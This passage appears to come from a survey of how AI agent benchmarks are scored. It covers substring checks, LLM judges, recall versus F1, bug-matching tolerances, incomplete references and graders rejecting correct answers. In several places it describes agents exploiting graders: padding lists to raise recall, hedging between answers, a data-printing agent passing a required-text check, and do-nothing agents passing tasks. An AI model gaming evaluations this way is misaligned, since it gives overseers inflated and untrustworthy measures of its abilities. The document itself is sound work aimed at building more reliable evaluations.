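Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates agents' scores by 1.4–5.2%, for two reasons. The substring rule ignores extra content, so an agent can include irrelevant information from the website and still pass. The LLM judge also accepts empty replies to tasks whose reference is "N/A" because no answer exists.

The range is not broken down by cause, so it is weak evidence about over-generation. According to the assessment sheet, a do-nothing agent passes about 4.4% of the tasks, so listing may again be the smaller part of the problem. The paper also contradicts itself by stating in its findings that WebArena's builders never validated the judge's accuracy, while crediting them in the assessment sheet for doing so.

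In the best-known example from this audit, the LLM judge accepted a wrong travel time from MIT to the airport. That error did not involve listing, and a substring check for the reference, "63", would have rejected the answer. The example shows that a judge can accept a reply with the wrong numbers, but it does not measure how often extra text lets a wrong answer through.

### Were the benchmarks repaired?

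Several groups have since corrected τ-bench, mostly by fixing its tasks. *SABER* (2025) reports an audit of the airline and retail sets that found contradictory booking policies and ambiguous instructions, such as "pay with the credit card" for customers with several cards on file. The audit led to a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. According to Princeton's page on the original airline set, *Benchmark*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in grading or specification. The page recommends a smaller set without them.

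Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released its own corrections in March 2026. In its *τ³-Bench* announcement, Sierra credits outside audits and contributors, including Amazon and Anthropic, and says the changes fix wrong expected actions and tighten the evaluation criteria. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks.

The airline matching rule did not change in that release. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the scoring code before and after it and finds that airline tasks keep both the database check and the required-output check. An agent that does nothing still passes some refusal tasks, unless the revision gave every one of them a required output.

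The retail tasks changed more. Of the 114 tasks, 112 are now set up to combine the database check with an LLM's judgment of written statements about the conversation. This removes the required-text check that the data-printing agent exploited. But only 40 tasks have any such statements, so the grade on the other 74 depends only on the database check. On those tasks, an agent could change an order correctly, give the customer false information about it, and still pass.

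Old scoring rules also stay in use because people want comparable results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents, includes 50 airline cases from τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench. It keeps the τ²-bench scoring formula unchanged for this reason. An LLM judge records whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but the verdict does not affect the score.

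WebArena Verified went further, replacing the substring checks with labeled answer fields. But WebChoreArena still uses the original functions, so whether padding an answer can raise a WebArena-style score depends on which benchmark produced the score.

### A rubric that scored the report's shape

A grader can fail to check an answer's content even without substring matching. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Agents must collect trade records from a simulated data service that sometimes fails or returns duplicates. They must then remove the duplicates and summary rows, and submit the records with a description of the data and a log of the run.

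The original grader was a program that awarded up to 100 points under six headings. For correctness, worth 30 points, it compared the number of submitted records with the number the agent had stated. For robustness, it gave credit for a log entry about retrying a failed request. It never compared the records with the true ones, although the benchmark generates its data from a known seed and could have supplied them.

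The team tested this rubric with prepared submissions:

- An empty data file with a tidy description and log scored 0.648 out of 1.
- Invented records with a consistent description scored 0.987.
- The correct records, also with a consistent description, scored 0.987 as well.
- Pairing the correct records with a contradictory description cost 0.398.

An agent that made up all its data would thus have lost no points, while one that described correct data badly would have lost many. The replacement score is F1, computed over whole records, and it counts duplicates and summary rows as errors. The invented records score 0 and the correct ones score 1. Extra records lower F1 but would not affect recall alone, which matters for any answer that is a list.

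On the benchmark's original leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The cause was the surrounding software, which retried requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result on the agent's behalf, not invented data. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the grader, the models remained tied because their submissions were identical. The scores spread out only when the models also had to do the work themselves, ranging from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

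The rubric did affect one conclusion about real runs. The team had registered a stress test in advance, and the predicted effect appeared under the rubric but disappeared when they re-graded the same runs against the true records. They now use F1 for their headline results, but the released benchmark still uses the old rubric by default.

### What ordinary agents do

Prepared submissions and trivial agents show which wrong answers a rule can accept. How much the rule raises a real agent's score depends on how often the agent gives such answers. If an agent solves 40% of its tasks and a tenth of its wrong answers contain the reference answer, a substring rule adds six percentage points to its score. The same rule adds almost nothing if the agent's wrong answers are always a single wrong name.

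In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) wrote fixed matching rules for 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems from Anthropic in which the agent analyzes an anonymized dataset. Kassis then tested the rules on 32 invented answers that should be rejected, including denials, hedges of the form "this or that", extra identifiers and numbers outside the allowed range. The default rules rejected only 16 of the 32.

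Most of the weakness was in rules that look for a name or a term. These rules graded 31 of the 60 problems and rejected one of ten bad answers. Rules that compare a set of sample identifiers rejected three of four bad answers.

Kassis then added three restrictions, which reject any answer that contains a negation, offers alternatives or runs past 15 words. Together they rejected 31 of the 32 bad answers and kept 16 of the 17 correct ones. The default rules had already rejected the other correct answer.

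The stricter rules made no difference on real output. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 420 attempts at the problems under several system prompts. It ran out of tokens or time in 171 of them, and the default rules accepted 223 of its final answers and rejected 25. The stricter rules also accepted all 223. Although the default rules could wrongly accept half of the invented answers, this test found no sign that the agent gained points by hedging or padding.

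If the 223 answers were independent, that result would make a padding rate above about 1.3% of passes unlikely. But the agent attempted the same problems up to seven times, so the answers are not independent and the true limit is higher. The result also comes from only one model. Nobody read the accepted answers to see whether they were right, so the test rules out certain forms of padding but not other false positives.

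The prompt probably matters most. It required the agent to end with a single line beginning "Answer:", and the grader checked only that line, so other candidates mentioned in the agent's analysis could not affect the grade. A grader that searches a whole conversation, as τ-bench's does for required text, lacks this protection. The BioMysteryBench result is therefore good evidence that a short answer field works, but it does little to show that agents seldom mention wrong candidates when they write freely.

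Two other experiments by Zhu and colleagues show that permissive checks can inflate scores even without a specially built trivial agent. One used CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. For one type of attack, the agent has to make the database pause, and the grader looked for the word "SLEEP" in the database log. That word appears in the log even if the SLEEP command never runs. Zhu and colleagues found that this check overstated performance by 32.5%, and CVE-Bench's developers replaced it.

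The other experiment concerns KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write programs for graphics processors. The grader varied the numbers in its test inputs but not the inputs' shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues added tests that varied these too, ran them on programs a model had already written, and found that the original grader had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

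In both cases, the grader can pass an ordinary failed attempt. An agent that fails at the database attack will still tend to write "SLEEP", and a program with a memory error often works on inputs of the usual shape. On BioMysteryBench, an ordinary failure is one wrong gene or species on the answer line, which does not match. For the same reason, a substring rule is most dangerous on tasks where an honest but confused agent would naturally mention several candidates, for example by summarizing an order history instead of picking out the last order.

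## How should lists, tables and sets of findings be scored?

Some tasks require a set of answers, such as every firm that changed its chief executive in a given quarter or every bug in a program. An agent can be partly right, and most benchmarks give partial credit. The amount depends on how the grader treats missing and extra items.

### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose the reference has five items. Agent X returns five items, four of them right. Agent Y returns fifty, including all five reference items.

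| | Items returned | Right items | Answer recall | Answer precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent Y | 50 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Answer recall ranks Y first, although anyone using Y's list would have to find and discard 45 wrong items. Answer precision ranks X first, but precision alone would give full marks to an agent that returned one safe item and stopped. F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two, here computed over whole items instead of words. With $P$ for answer precision, $R$ for answer recall, and $S$ and $G$ for the agent's set and the reference set as before,

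$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|S\cap G|}{|S|+|G|}$$

This gives 0.8 for X and about 0.18 for Y. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, while an ordinary average would give Y 0.55.

Some users would rather read extra items than miss one. A more general formula, $F_\beta$, treats recall as $\beta$ times as important as precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

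With $\beta = 3$, agent Y rises to 0.53 and X stays at 0.80. Y takes the lead only when $\beta$ exceeds about 5.9.

F1 discourages padding less than it might seem to. Let an agent have $t$ right items in a list of $s$, with $g$ items in the reference, and let it consider one more item that has probability $p$ of being right. Its expected F1 goes from $2t/(s+g)$ to $2(t+p)/(s+g+1)$, which is an increase exactly when

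$$p > \frac{t}{s+g} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Agent X therefore gains from adding any item with more than a 40% chance of being right. For an agent whose F1 is 0.10, the threshold is 5%.

### Do agents list too much or too little?

CodeProbe, a tool that scores coding agents on tasks drawn from its author's code repositories, briefly used recall as a reward. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains that an agent could have earned a perfect 1.0 by returning the entire repository, because recall penalizes only omissions. Jarmak withdrew the rule the next day and made F1 the default, though individual tasks can still be set to use recall.

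That episode shows what the rule allowed, but not how ordinary systems behave under it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *QO-BENCH*, which has 785 questions about corporate events reported in 22,984 news articles, such as which firms bought other companies in both 2012 and 2022. The benchmark scores answers by recall. To find out whether long lists were inflating the scores, they compared the size of each answer with the size of its reference on the 735 questions that call for a list.

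| System | Answer recall | Median list size, relative to reference | Lists over twice the reference size | Empty answers | F1 on non-empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the right articles | 52.2% | 0.67 | 1.2% | 17.1% | 66.5% |
| One search, then an answer | 25.2% | 0.50 | 4.9% | 32.7% | 38.6% |
| Up to five searches, then an answer | 23.9% | 0.25 | 10.7% | 48.8% | 41.3% |
| Events extracted into a database, then queried | 37.9% | 1.75 | 41.9% | 11.8% | 31.3% |

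The most common fault was listing too few items. Even the model that was given the right articles typically listed two thirds as many items as the reference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recall did not reward listing too many items, and the results support this for the systems that write their answers after a search.

The database system is the exception. It lists more items than the others and has the highest recall of the three systems that must find their own evidence. Zhang and colleagues say its extra items are real events missing from the reference. For one question about 2013, the reference lists two firms, and the system also returned Trimble, which did announce and complete acquisitions that year. They do not count how many of the extra items are real events, so part of the system's recall advantage may come from listing more.

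The database system has the lowest average F1 of the three, but that ranking depends on leaving empty answers out of the average. This helps the system that ran several searches, because it returned nothing on almost half the questions. If empty answers count as zero, the averages become about 28% for the database system, 26% for the single search and 21% for the repeated searches, which puts the database system first again by less than two points.

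These systems were also not optimized for recall. Training or selecting agents on a recall score would favor longer lists, which was Jarmak's concern.

### Extra columns in a database result

An agent's table can have extra rows or extra columns. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 632 database tasks taken from business use, and 392 of them have a table as the answer. Its grader compares the agent's table with the reference one column at a time. It passes the answer if every required reference column appears somewhere in the agent's table, and it ignores all other columns.

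The rule allows extra columns because many questions do not say which columns to return. One task is to produce "a detailed report on the year-to-date performance of the Magnificent 7 stocks". A sensible analyst might include the company name, the latest price or the market value, so requiring identical tables would reject many good reports. The grader checks only the ticker symbol and the change since the start of the year, so these additions do not cause a failure.

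The rule is much stricter than a substring check in one respect, because it compares whole columns. An agent that returns too many rows fails because its columns are the wrong length. Returning the entire source table would not work, because the agent still has to select the right rows and calculate the right values.

An agent can, however, hedge between calculations. Suppose a question asks for each store's growth and the reference answer holds percentage growth. An agent that cannot tell whether the question means percentages or dollars can return a column of each and pass. If the question is ambiguous, returning both may be the most helpful reply. If the question or the attached documents show which is meant, the agent has passed without committing to an answer, much like the agent that gave two dates for the shampoo order.

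Lei and colleagues report that the rule allowing extra columns greatly reduces false negatives without adding false positives, but they give no figures for either. They also tested whether the grader would reject a set of false results. They argue that the rule is hard to exploit because the reference values come from long calculations. This is convincing for random guesses, but less so for an agent that has narrowed the problem to two plausible formulas and shows both results. Re-grading saved answers with extra columns forbidden, then having a person read each answer whose verdict changed, would measure the rule's effect directly.

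At least one team has designed an agent around the rule that allows extra columns. ReFoRCE (Deng, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) writes down the expected format of its answer before it writes the query. Its instructions permit additional columns for ambiguous terms, and Deng and colleagues point out that Spider 2.0 accepts them. For a task that needs only barcodes, the planned answer also has a "copy number" column. ReFoRCE scored 31.26 on the version of the benchmark hosted on the Snowflake database service, where an earlier agent scored about 20. It also compressed the table descriptions, explored the data first and took votes among parallel runs, so we can't tell from the score how much the extra columns contributed.

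### When does a reported bug match a known one?

A program can usually tell whether two firms or database columns are the same. But two descriptions of the same software bug may share hardly any words, so graders often compare the type of bug and its location in the code instead. The result then depends on how close the locations have to be to count as a match.

Snyk VulnBench 2.0 has 108 known vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare AI security agents with Snyk Code, a conventional source code scanner. They all work for Snyk, so they were testing their own company's product. A vulnerability here is usually a path from a source, where an attacker's input enters the program, to a sink, where the program does something dangerous with it. To earn credit, a finding must name the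 right type of vulnerability and, for most paths, place both the source and the sink within two lines of their reference locations.

Tal and colleagues then re-graded the saved findings with other tolerances. The table shows how many of the 108 vulnerabilities each tool matched.

| Tool and model | Exact line | Within 2 lines | Within 10 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 85 | 89 | 89 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 79 | 85 | 88 at most |
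| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 45 | 61 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 35 | 63 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 34 | 71 |

The score of Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, depends heavily on the line tolerance. With the Sol model, it matches 2 vulnerabilities on exact lines and 71 within ten lines. Accepting any location in the right file would raise the count to 80, and requiring only the right vulnerability type would raise it to 88. The order of its three models also reverses, with Luna first within two lines and last within ten.

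The reason is that Codex Security often reports a line above the sink, where the dangerous operation happens. In one application, a function builds a shell command from text that an attacker can control and runs it on line 16, but Codex Security reported line 10, where the function begins. When it named the right file but missed the sink, its nearest reported line was typically six lines too high, excluding cases where that line was also the source. A developer who opened the function at line 10 would probably see the problem, so many of these misses look like false negatives of the matching rule. Tal and colleagues reply that a precise line makes a finding useful. That standard is harsh for a tool whose reports people read, though reasonable for one that edits code automatically.

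The top of the ranking changes less. Snyk Code and Claude Code with Opus 5 took the first two places under all 20 alternative rules that Tal and colleagues tried. Snyk Code came first under 18 of them, and Claude Code came first under the two that accept any line in the right file. Under the main rule, the two tools disagree on only 28 vulnerabilities, split 16 to 12, which is too even to establish that either tool is better.

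Accepting any finding in the right file, however, would give agents credit for describing the wrong fault. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on SecPRBench, a set of 265 real code changes that each introduced a known vulnerability, in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Its LLM judge credits a finding only if it explains the cause of the vulnerability. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported something in a file that contains the flaw but described a different fault. In one change to curl, a file-transfer program, the flaw was a reference to memory that the program had already freed. All eight models reported a problem in that file, but four said that the program never freed the memory, and others called it a logic error.

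The judge credited 1,341 of the 2,120 reviews, or 63%. If a report in the right file had been enough, the figure would have been about 88%. Yang and colleagues also ran the agents on versions of the same changes with the target flaw repaired. Matching by location alone would still have credited about three in four of those reviews, so it mostly measures whether the agent commented on the code it was shown.

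The 68% depends on whether the judge was right to reject those findings, and Yang and colleagues did not re-check all of them. They examined 25 cases in which a second judge model disagreed with the first, and agreed with the first judge in 21.

A better test is whether the same repair would remove both problems. A report that points six lines too high can then still match, but one that describes a different fault on the same line should not. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) matches bugs this way. A program first discards pairs with little in common in wording, code or location, and a language model then decides whether fixing the underlying cause of either bug would also fix the other. On a test set with 67 expert-confirmed matches, the model found 65 or 66 in every run and added at most one false match.

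The test also works where there are no line numbers. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compares the concerns in AI-written reviews of research papers with those of the official reviewers. Two concerns are an exact match if fixing one fixes the other, a partial match if they belong to the same family of issue but differ in scope, and only related if they are on nearby topics. For example, if the official reviewer wants a stronger baseline on one dataset, an AI review that asks for stronger baselines throughout would be a partial match, and one that asks for more datasets would probably be only related.

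Jin counts exact and partial matches and excludes related ones. Under that rule, two of the review systems recovered 44% of the official concerns on rejected papers, and a third, running on the same model, recovered 17%. Counting related concerns could only raise these figures. The match categories are also hard to separate in practice. In 59% of the matching errors found in Jin's audit, one concern included the other plus further demands.

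### One match for each finding

Even with a good test for whether two findings match, the grader needs a rule for counting matches. Suppose an agent reports the same bug five times in different words. If every report counts as a match, the list scores 100% precision with only one useful item. Conversely, a vague finding such as "user input is not checked" might match ten different vulnerabilities and earn credit for all of them.

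One-to-one matching prevents both. Each finding can earn credit for at most one reference item, and each reference item can give credit to at most one finding. If the grader makes $M$ such pairs, then

$$P = \frac{M}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{M}{|G|}$$

The order in which the grader pairs findings with bugs can change the number of matches. Suppose finding A matches bugs 1 and 2, and finding B matches only bug 1. A grader that takes the first available pair may match A to bug 1 and leave B unmatched. Matching A to bug 2 and B to bug 1 gives two matches. Standard algorithms find the largest possible number of pairs, but when Tal and colleagues switched to one, no tool's count changed.

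Dropping the one-to-one rule had a larger effect. Claude Code with Opus 5 rose from 85 matches to 89, tying Snyk Code, which stayed at 89. Some of the extra matches are fair, because two vulnerable paths can end at the same dangerous line and one good report may cover both.

Duplicates also affect PROBE's precision figures, which count every finding that matches a known bug. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported 5,019 findings, of which about 407 matched, but the matches covered only about 373 different bugs. Counting each bug once would lower its precision from 8.1% to about 7.4%. The drop is small here but would be larger for an agent that reported more duplicates.

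### Unmatched findings may be real

The main objection to penalizing extra items is that the reference may be incomplete. Nobody knows every bug in a large program, so a finding that matches nothing in the reference may be a mistake or a real bug missing from the reference, and precision and F1 count it as an error either way.

In PROBE, Paina and colleagues asked ten models to find bugs in 20 code repositories as they stood at the start of 2025. The reference set was 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best run found 20.8% of them, and no run had a precision above 8.1%.

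Even a perfect agent would have scored well below 100% precision. Paina and colleagues estimate, from the rate at which old bugs were being fixed, that the maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of them over five to ten years. An agent that reported exactly those bugs would match only the 2,457 already fixed, for a precision of 26% to 47%.

They therefore checked whether the findings were real in a separate step. For nine of the models they drew 100 findings each and gave them to a panel of language models, which had to write a working demonstration of each bug. Two models judged every finding, and two others took the cases on which the first pair disagreed. The panel confirmed 96% of the findings that matched the reference and 84% of those that did not. If $p$ is the precision against the reference, and $v_m$ and $v_u$ are the shares of matched and unmatched findings that are real,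 the share of all findings that are real is

$$p\,v_m + (1-p)\,v_u$$

With a precision of 7%, the share of real bugs is 0.07 × 0.96 + 0.93 × 0.84, or about 85%. Treating the 7% precision as that share would have understated it by a factor of about twelve.

The 85% may be too high because it excludes findings on which the panel reached no conclusion, and these hard cases may be real less often than the rest. A person also graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with 93% of them, but that figure also excludes 49 findings that either the person or the panel found inconclusive.

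A bug can also be real without anybody wanting it fixed. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would fix only 21% to 27% of the agents' findings within ten years. The agents reported many small errors in arithmetic and comparisons, while the maintainers more often repaired code that failed to handle some kind of valid input. Precision against the maintainers' fixes measures how well an agent anticipates what maintainers will fix, but it is a poor measure of whether the agent's findings are true.

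Low precision still had some value as a warning about false findings. For three of the four models with the lowest precision, 64% to 73% of findings were confirmed, compared with 89% to 95% for the other models.

When F1 is this low, it does little to penalize long lists, because extra findings raise the score if the share that match the reference is more than half the current F1. GPT-5.6 Sol reported 3,903 findings at its low effort setting and 8,285 at its high one. Only about 6% of the additional findings matched the reference, but this was above the 4.5% needed to raise its F1, which went from 9.0% to 10.2%.

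Snyk VulnBench shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Tal and colleagues examined 15 groups of unmatched findings that at least three AI configurations had reported and Snyk Code had not. Thirteen groups were real problems. Seven of these were vulnerabilities of the types the benchmark scores but were missing from the reference, and tests on the running applications showed that all seven could be exploited. Findings reported by several tools are more likely to be real than findings from a single tool, so this proportion would not apply to the other unmatched findings.

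Sometimes the reference is incomplete on purpose. Snyk Code reported 425 findings and 89 of them matched, a precision of 21%. But most of the others were types of problem that the benchmark does not cover, such as passwords written into the code. Among findings of the covered types, precision was 69%. Removing out-of-scope items before calculating precision takes little effort and does not require anyone to judge whether they are real.

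When nobody can check the unmatched items, the share of items that match the reference is best read as a lower limit on precision. QO-Bench takes this position. It examined 1,376 of 16,414 available corporate events and admitted 614 to its reference, so it calls an item outside the reference "unjudged" rather than wrong. Ignoring unmatched items altogether would bring back the weakness of recall, because invented items would not lower the score.

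### Limits on list length

Scoring only the first $K$ items controls padding without requiring a verdict on every extra item. With $K = 5$, if agent Y's fifty items were in random order, the first five would contain half a right item on average, and its average recall would fall from 1.00 to 0.10. If Y had put its five right items first, its recall would stay at 1.00. The limit therefore rewards an agent for knowing which of its items are best, and the task instructions should require it to list them from best to worst.

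The strictest limit is to score a single item. Yang and colleagues report how often the first finding in a review identified the target vulnerability, as a measure for developers who read no further. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the targets anywhere in its reports, but its first finding identified the target in only 46.4% to 55.5% of the tasks. The figure is a range because the judge's explanation did not always make clear which finding had earned the credit. GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% of the targets and identified the target first in 43.8% to 46.4% of the tasks. Grok's lead therefore falls from 22 points to between zero and 12. Incomplete references also affect this measure, since the first finding may be a real flaw that the reference omits.

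Jin uses a limit for another purpose, counting only the most severe concerns in each AI review so that adding trivial ones doesn't improve its score. The measure is the share of concerns on accepted papers that the review wrongly presents as a reason for rejection. A review with three such concerns out of six scores 50%. Without the limit, adding six trivial remarks would improve the score to 25%, although the author would still face the same three unjustified objections. The systems Jin compared averaged between 4.8 and 11.5 concerns per paper, so differences in length could otherwise easily distort the ranking.

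The right value of $K$ depends on the size of the reference. If $K$ equals the number of reference items and the agent fills its list, precision and recall are equal, so it doesn't matter which is reported. But publishing that $K$ tells the agent how many items to look for, and working that out may be part of what the task is testing. If $K$ is smaller than the reference, recall cannot exceed $K/|G|$. The repository with the most known bugs in PROBE has 512, so an agent limited to 50 findings there could not reach 10% recall.

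## How often are correct answers rejected, and why?

If a grader's list of known bugs is incomplete, it counts real bugs missing from the list as errors. Correct answers to simpler questions can also be rejected because the matching rule is too strict, the grading program doesn't find the answer in the agent's output, or the reference answer is too narrow or wrong.

| Cause | Example | What would fix it |
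|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The agent names a picture "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepts only names such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg" | Comparing meanings |
| Number format | The agent gives a growth rate as 0.0441, and the reference is 4.41 (percent) | Converting both numbers to one format |
| Right answer lost in long output | The agent reports 0.61, but the program picks up a 2 from its code | A better search for the answer, or a shorter answer |
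| Valid alternative missing from the reference | The agent adds a spreadsheet column at position D, and the script checks only column C | A wider reference |
| Wrong reference | The reference for "grades 1 through 12" includes kindergarten | A correct reference |

The picture and spreadsheet examples come from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on checking the work of agents that operate a desktop computer. The paper also describes a script that failed an agent for finishing a task with typed commands instead of the graphical interface.

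### An audit of 150 recorded failures

To find out how often graders reject successful attempts, Dong and colleagues collected 150 public trajectories that benchmark graders had marked as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld and 93 from four web benchmarks, including VisualWebArena, a relative of WebArena whose tasks depend on images. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each read every trajectory with its screenshots. They labeled each trajectory a real failure, a success the grader had rejected, a broken task, or unclear.

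Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the trajectories without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. A majority vote settled any disagreement between the two groups. The other 46 trajectories kept the label the models had agreed on.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Real failures | Wrongly rejected successes | Broken tasks | Unclear |
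|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 (21.7%) | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 |

Of the 150 fail verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, but only 16 (10.7%) were grading errors in the narrow sense. AssistantBench has the same share of wrong verdicts as WebArena, but for an unrelated reason. Its agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls on the live web, and a better matching rule would not have helped them.

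All five of WebArena's errors came from matching strings. WorkArena may have had no errors because it checks fields in business records, which usually have one right value. OSWorld also checks the final state, but a desktop task can end in many acceptable states, and its scripts rejected eight correct solutions that the script writers had apparently not foreseen. Checking the state instead of the text therefore doesn't prevent all false negatives.

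These samples are small. By the method that Dong and colleagues use for their overall intervals, five errors in 23 are compatible with a true share of 10% to 42%, and no errors in 24 are compatible with a true share of up to 14%. The audit is decent evidence that graders reject correct results at a noticeable rate, but its samples are too small to show reliably which benchmark is worst.

The labels are uncertain too. On the 104 trajectories that people reviewed, Claude Sonnet thought 7.7% of the fail verdicts were wrong, while one of the human groups thought 20.2% were. These trajectories were harder than average because they included every case on which the models disagreed. The models also found fewer wrongly rejected successes without screenshots (8 instead of 14 for GPT-5.5, and 6 instead of 10 for Claude), so an audit of text logs alone will probably miss many of them.

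### From failures to a success rate

Suppose an agent has a reported success rate of 40%. If 10.7% of its failures are really successes, and none of its passes are really failures, then its true success rate is

$$s = m + (1-m)f = 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.107 = 0.464$$

where $m$ is the reported rate and $f$ is the share of fail verdicts that are wrong. The audit's 95% interval for $f$ is 6.7% to 16.6%, which puts the true rate between 44% and 50%.

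The same $f$ would not apply to a much better agent, because real failures become rarer as agents improve and wrong rejections make up a larger share of the recorded failures. In this example the grader rejects 6.4 of the agent's 46.4 successes, a false negative rate of 13.8%. If that rate stayed the same, an agent that truly solves 90% of the tasks would have a reported rate of about 78%, and 55% of its recorded failures would be grading errors. For an agent that truly solves 20%, that share would be about 3%.

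The assumption that there are no false positives is harder to defend. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit cannot test it. It may hold on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. *Agentic Reward Modeling* reports that a manual check of every trajectory the scripts had passed there found no false positives. The assumption looks doubtful for the web benchmarks, where Lù and colleagues found that only 83.8% of the passes from official rules were real successes. At a reported success rate of 40%, that would mean 6.5 points of false passes, which would almost exactly cancel the 6.4 points of false failures.

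The recall of 55.9% for the same rules can be consistent with the audit's 10.7%, even though it looks far worse, because the two figures have different denominators. Both would occur if agents truly solved about a fifth of their tasks.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, looked for both wrong passes and wrong failures. Three experts read 496 runs from four benchmarks of tool-calling agents and disagreed with the grader on 92 (18.5%). That total includes wrong passes, so it can't be used as $f$ in the formula. One cause of the wrong failures was that some graders required the agent to follow the same steps as the reference, and failed agents that reached a valid result another way.

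### How much is due to format?

The causes of rejected answers have been counted for ELT-Bench, a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines. The agent loads data from several sources into a warehouse, then writes database queries that turn it into a set of required tables. The grader compares every column with a reference column, and a table passes only if all its columns match. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 46 of 203 tables, or 22.7%.

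Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, examined the 660 columns that did not match in the tables the agent had produced. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to write a query that would reproduce the reference values for each column, and a data engineer reviewed every diagnosis:

- The agent had made a mistake in 442 columns (67.0%).
- The comparison was too rigid in 156 (23.6%).
- The description of the column was ambiguous in 32 (4.8%).
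- The reference was wrong in 30 (4.5%).

The paper calls the 156 cases "evaluation false positives", but they are false negatives in the usual sense, since the grader rejected correct results. In one case, the task described a column only as "The GNP growth rate of the country", and the agent gave the rates as fractions, such as 0.0441. The grader marked all 178 values in the column wrong because each was exactly a hundredth of the reference value. Other columns failed because they held "true" where the reference had 1, or because their rows were in a different order, which the task had not ruled out.

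Relaxing these comparisons raised the number of passing tables from 46 to 61. Removing the 30 columns with wrong references, without relaxing the comparisons, raised it to 50. Making both changes raised it to 66, a pass rate of 32.5%. The original scoring had therefore rejected 20 of the 66 tables that passed after both changes.

The new, looser comparison could have accepted wrong columns, so Zanoli and colleagues asked three engineers to judge a sample without knowing how either version had graded it. The engineers accepted all 20 sampled columns that only the new version had passed. They also accepted at least seven of the 15 that both versions had rejected (the paper's figures for this group are inconsistent), so the corrected benchmark probably still rejects some correct answers.

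The 23.6% figure can't be assumed to hold for other benchmarks, because a pipeline produces whole columns of numbers, dates and true/false values, which have many equivalent forms. On a benchmark of names or short facts, paraphrase would presumably matter more and number format less.

### Answers buried in long output

Zheng and Hsu tested LAMBDA, a data-analysis system, on 153 numerical questions. Even when LAMBDA calculated the right number, the grader had to find it in the output. A program that took the last number in the output recognized 26% of the right answers, one that searched for the relevant passage recognized 86%, and adding a language model raised this to 97%.

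The last number is such a poor guess because LAMBDA is instructed to end each turn with suggestions for next steps. This suits a conversation but leaves a numbered list at the bottom of the output. When the right answer was a proportion of 0.20, the last-number program extracted 2, the number of a step. On a question about a confidence interval, it extracted 0.05, which was one minus the confidence level.

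Searching for the right passage avoids most of these errors, but not all. In one case, LAMBDA had to calculate the probability that a borrower has a mortgage or owns a home. It calculated 0.61 and stated it twice, then printed the first rows of a 55-column table. The program selected LAMBDA's code as the most relevant passage and extracted the 2 from an instruction to round to two decimal places. In another run, LAMBDA did the same calculation, but the program selected a different passage and the answer passed.

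The 86% is also partly due to a lenient rule. When the chosen passage contains several numbers, the program takes the one closest to the reference and passes it if it is within 2%. In effect, the program uses the answer key to decide which answer the agent meant. A response that mentioned two rival estimates would pass if either were right, just as a list of dates passes a substring check. The rule did no visible harm on the 81 wrong answers here, but an agent that hedged more could benefit from it unintentionally.

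#### Asking for a bare number

All of those figures depend on a follow-up request. If the program found no number in LAMBDA's response, or more than three candidates, it prompted LAMBDA up to two times for a single number with no explanation. It did this on 98 of the 153 tasks, and on 94 of those LAMBDA then gave an answer that the program could grade.

| | Recall with follow-up requests | Recall without them |
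|---|---|---|
| Passage search with strict comparison | 86% | 24% |
| Same, with a language model for the failures | 97% | 35% |

Zheng and Hsu interpret the request mainly as a reminder about format. One piece of evidence is that the language-model grader passed 70 tasks with the original question repeated and 71 without it, so LAMBDA had apparently not forgotten what it was supposed to find.

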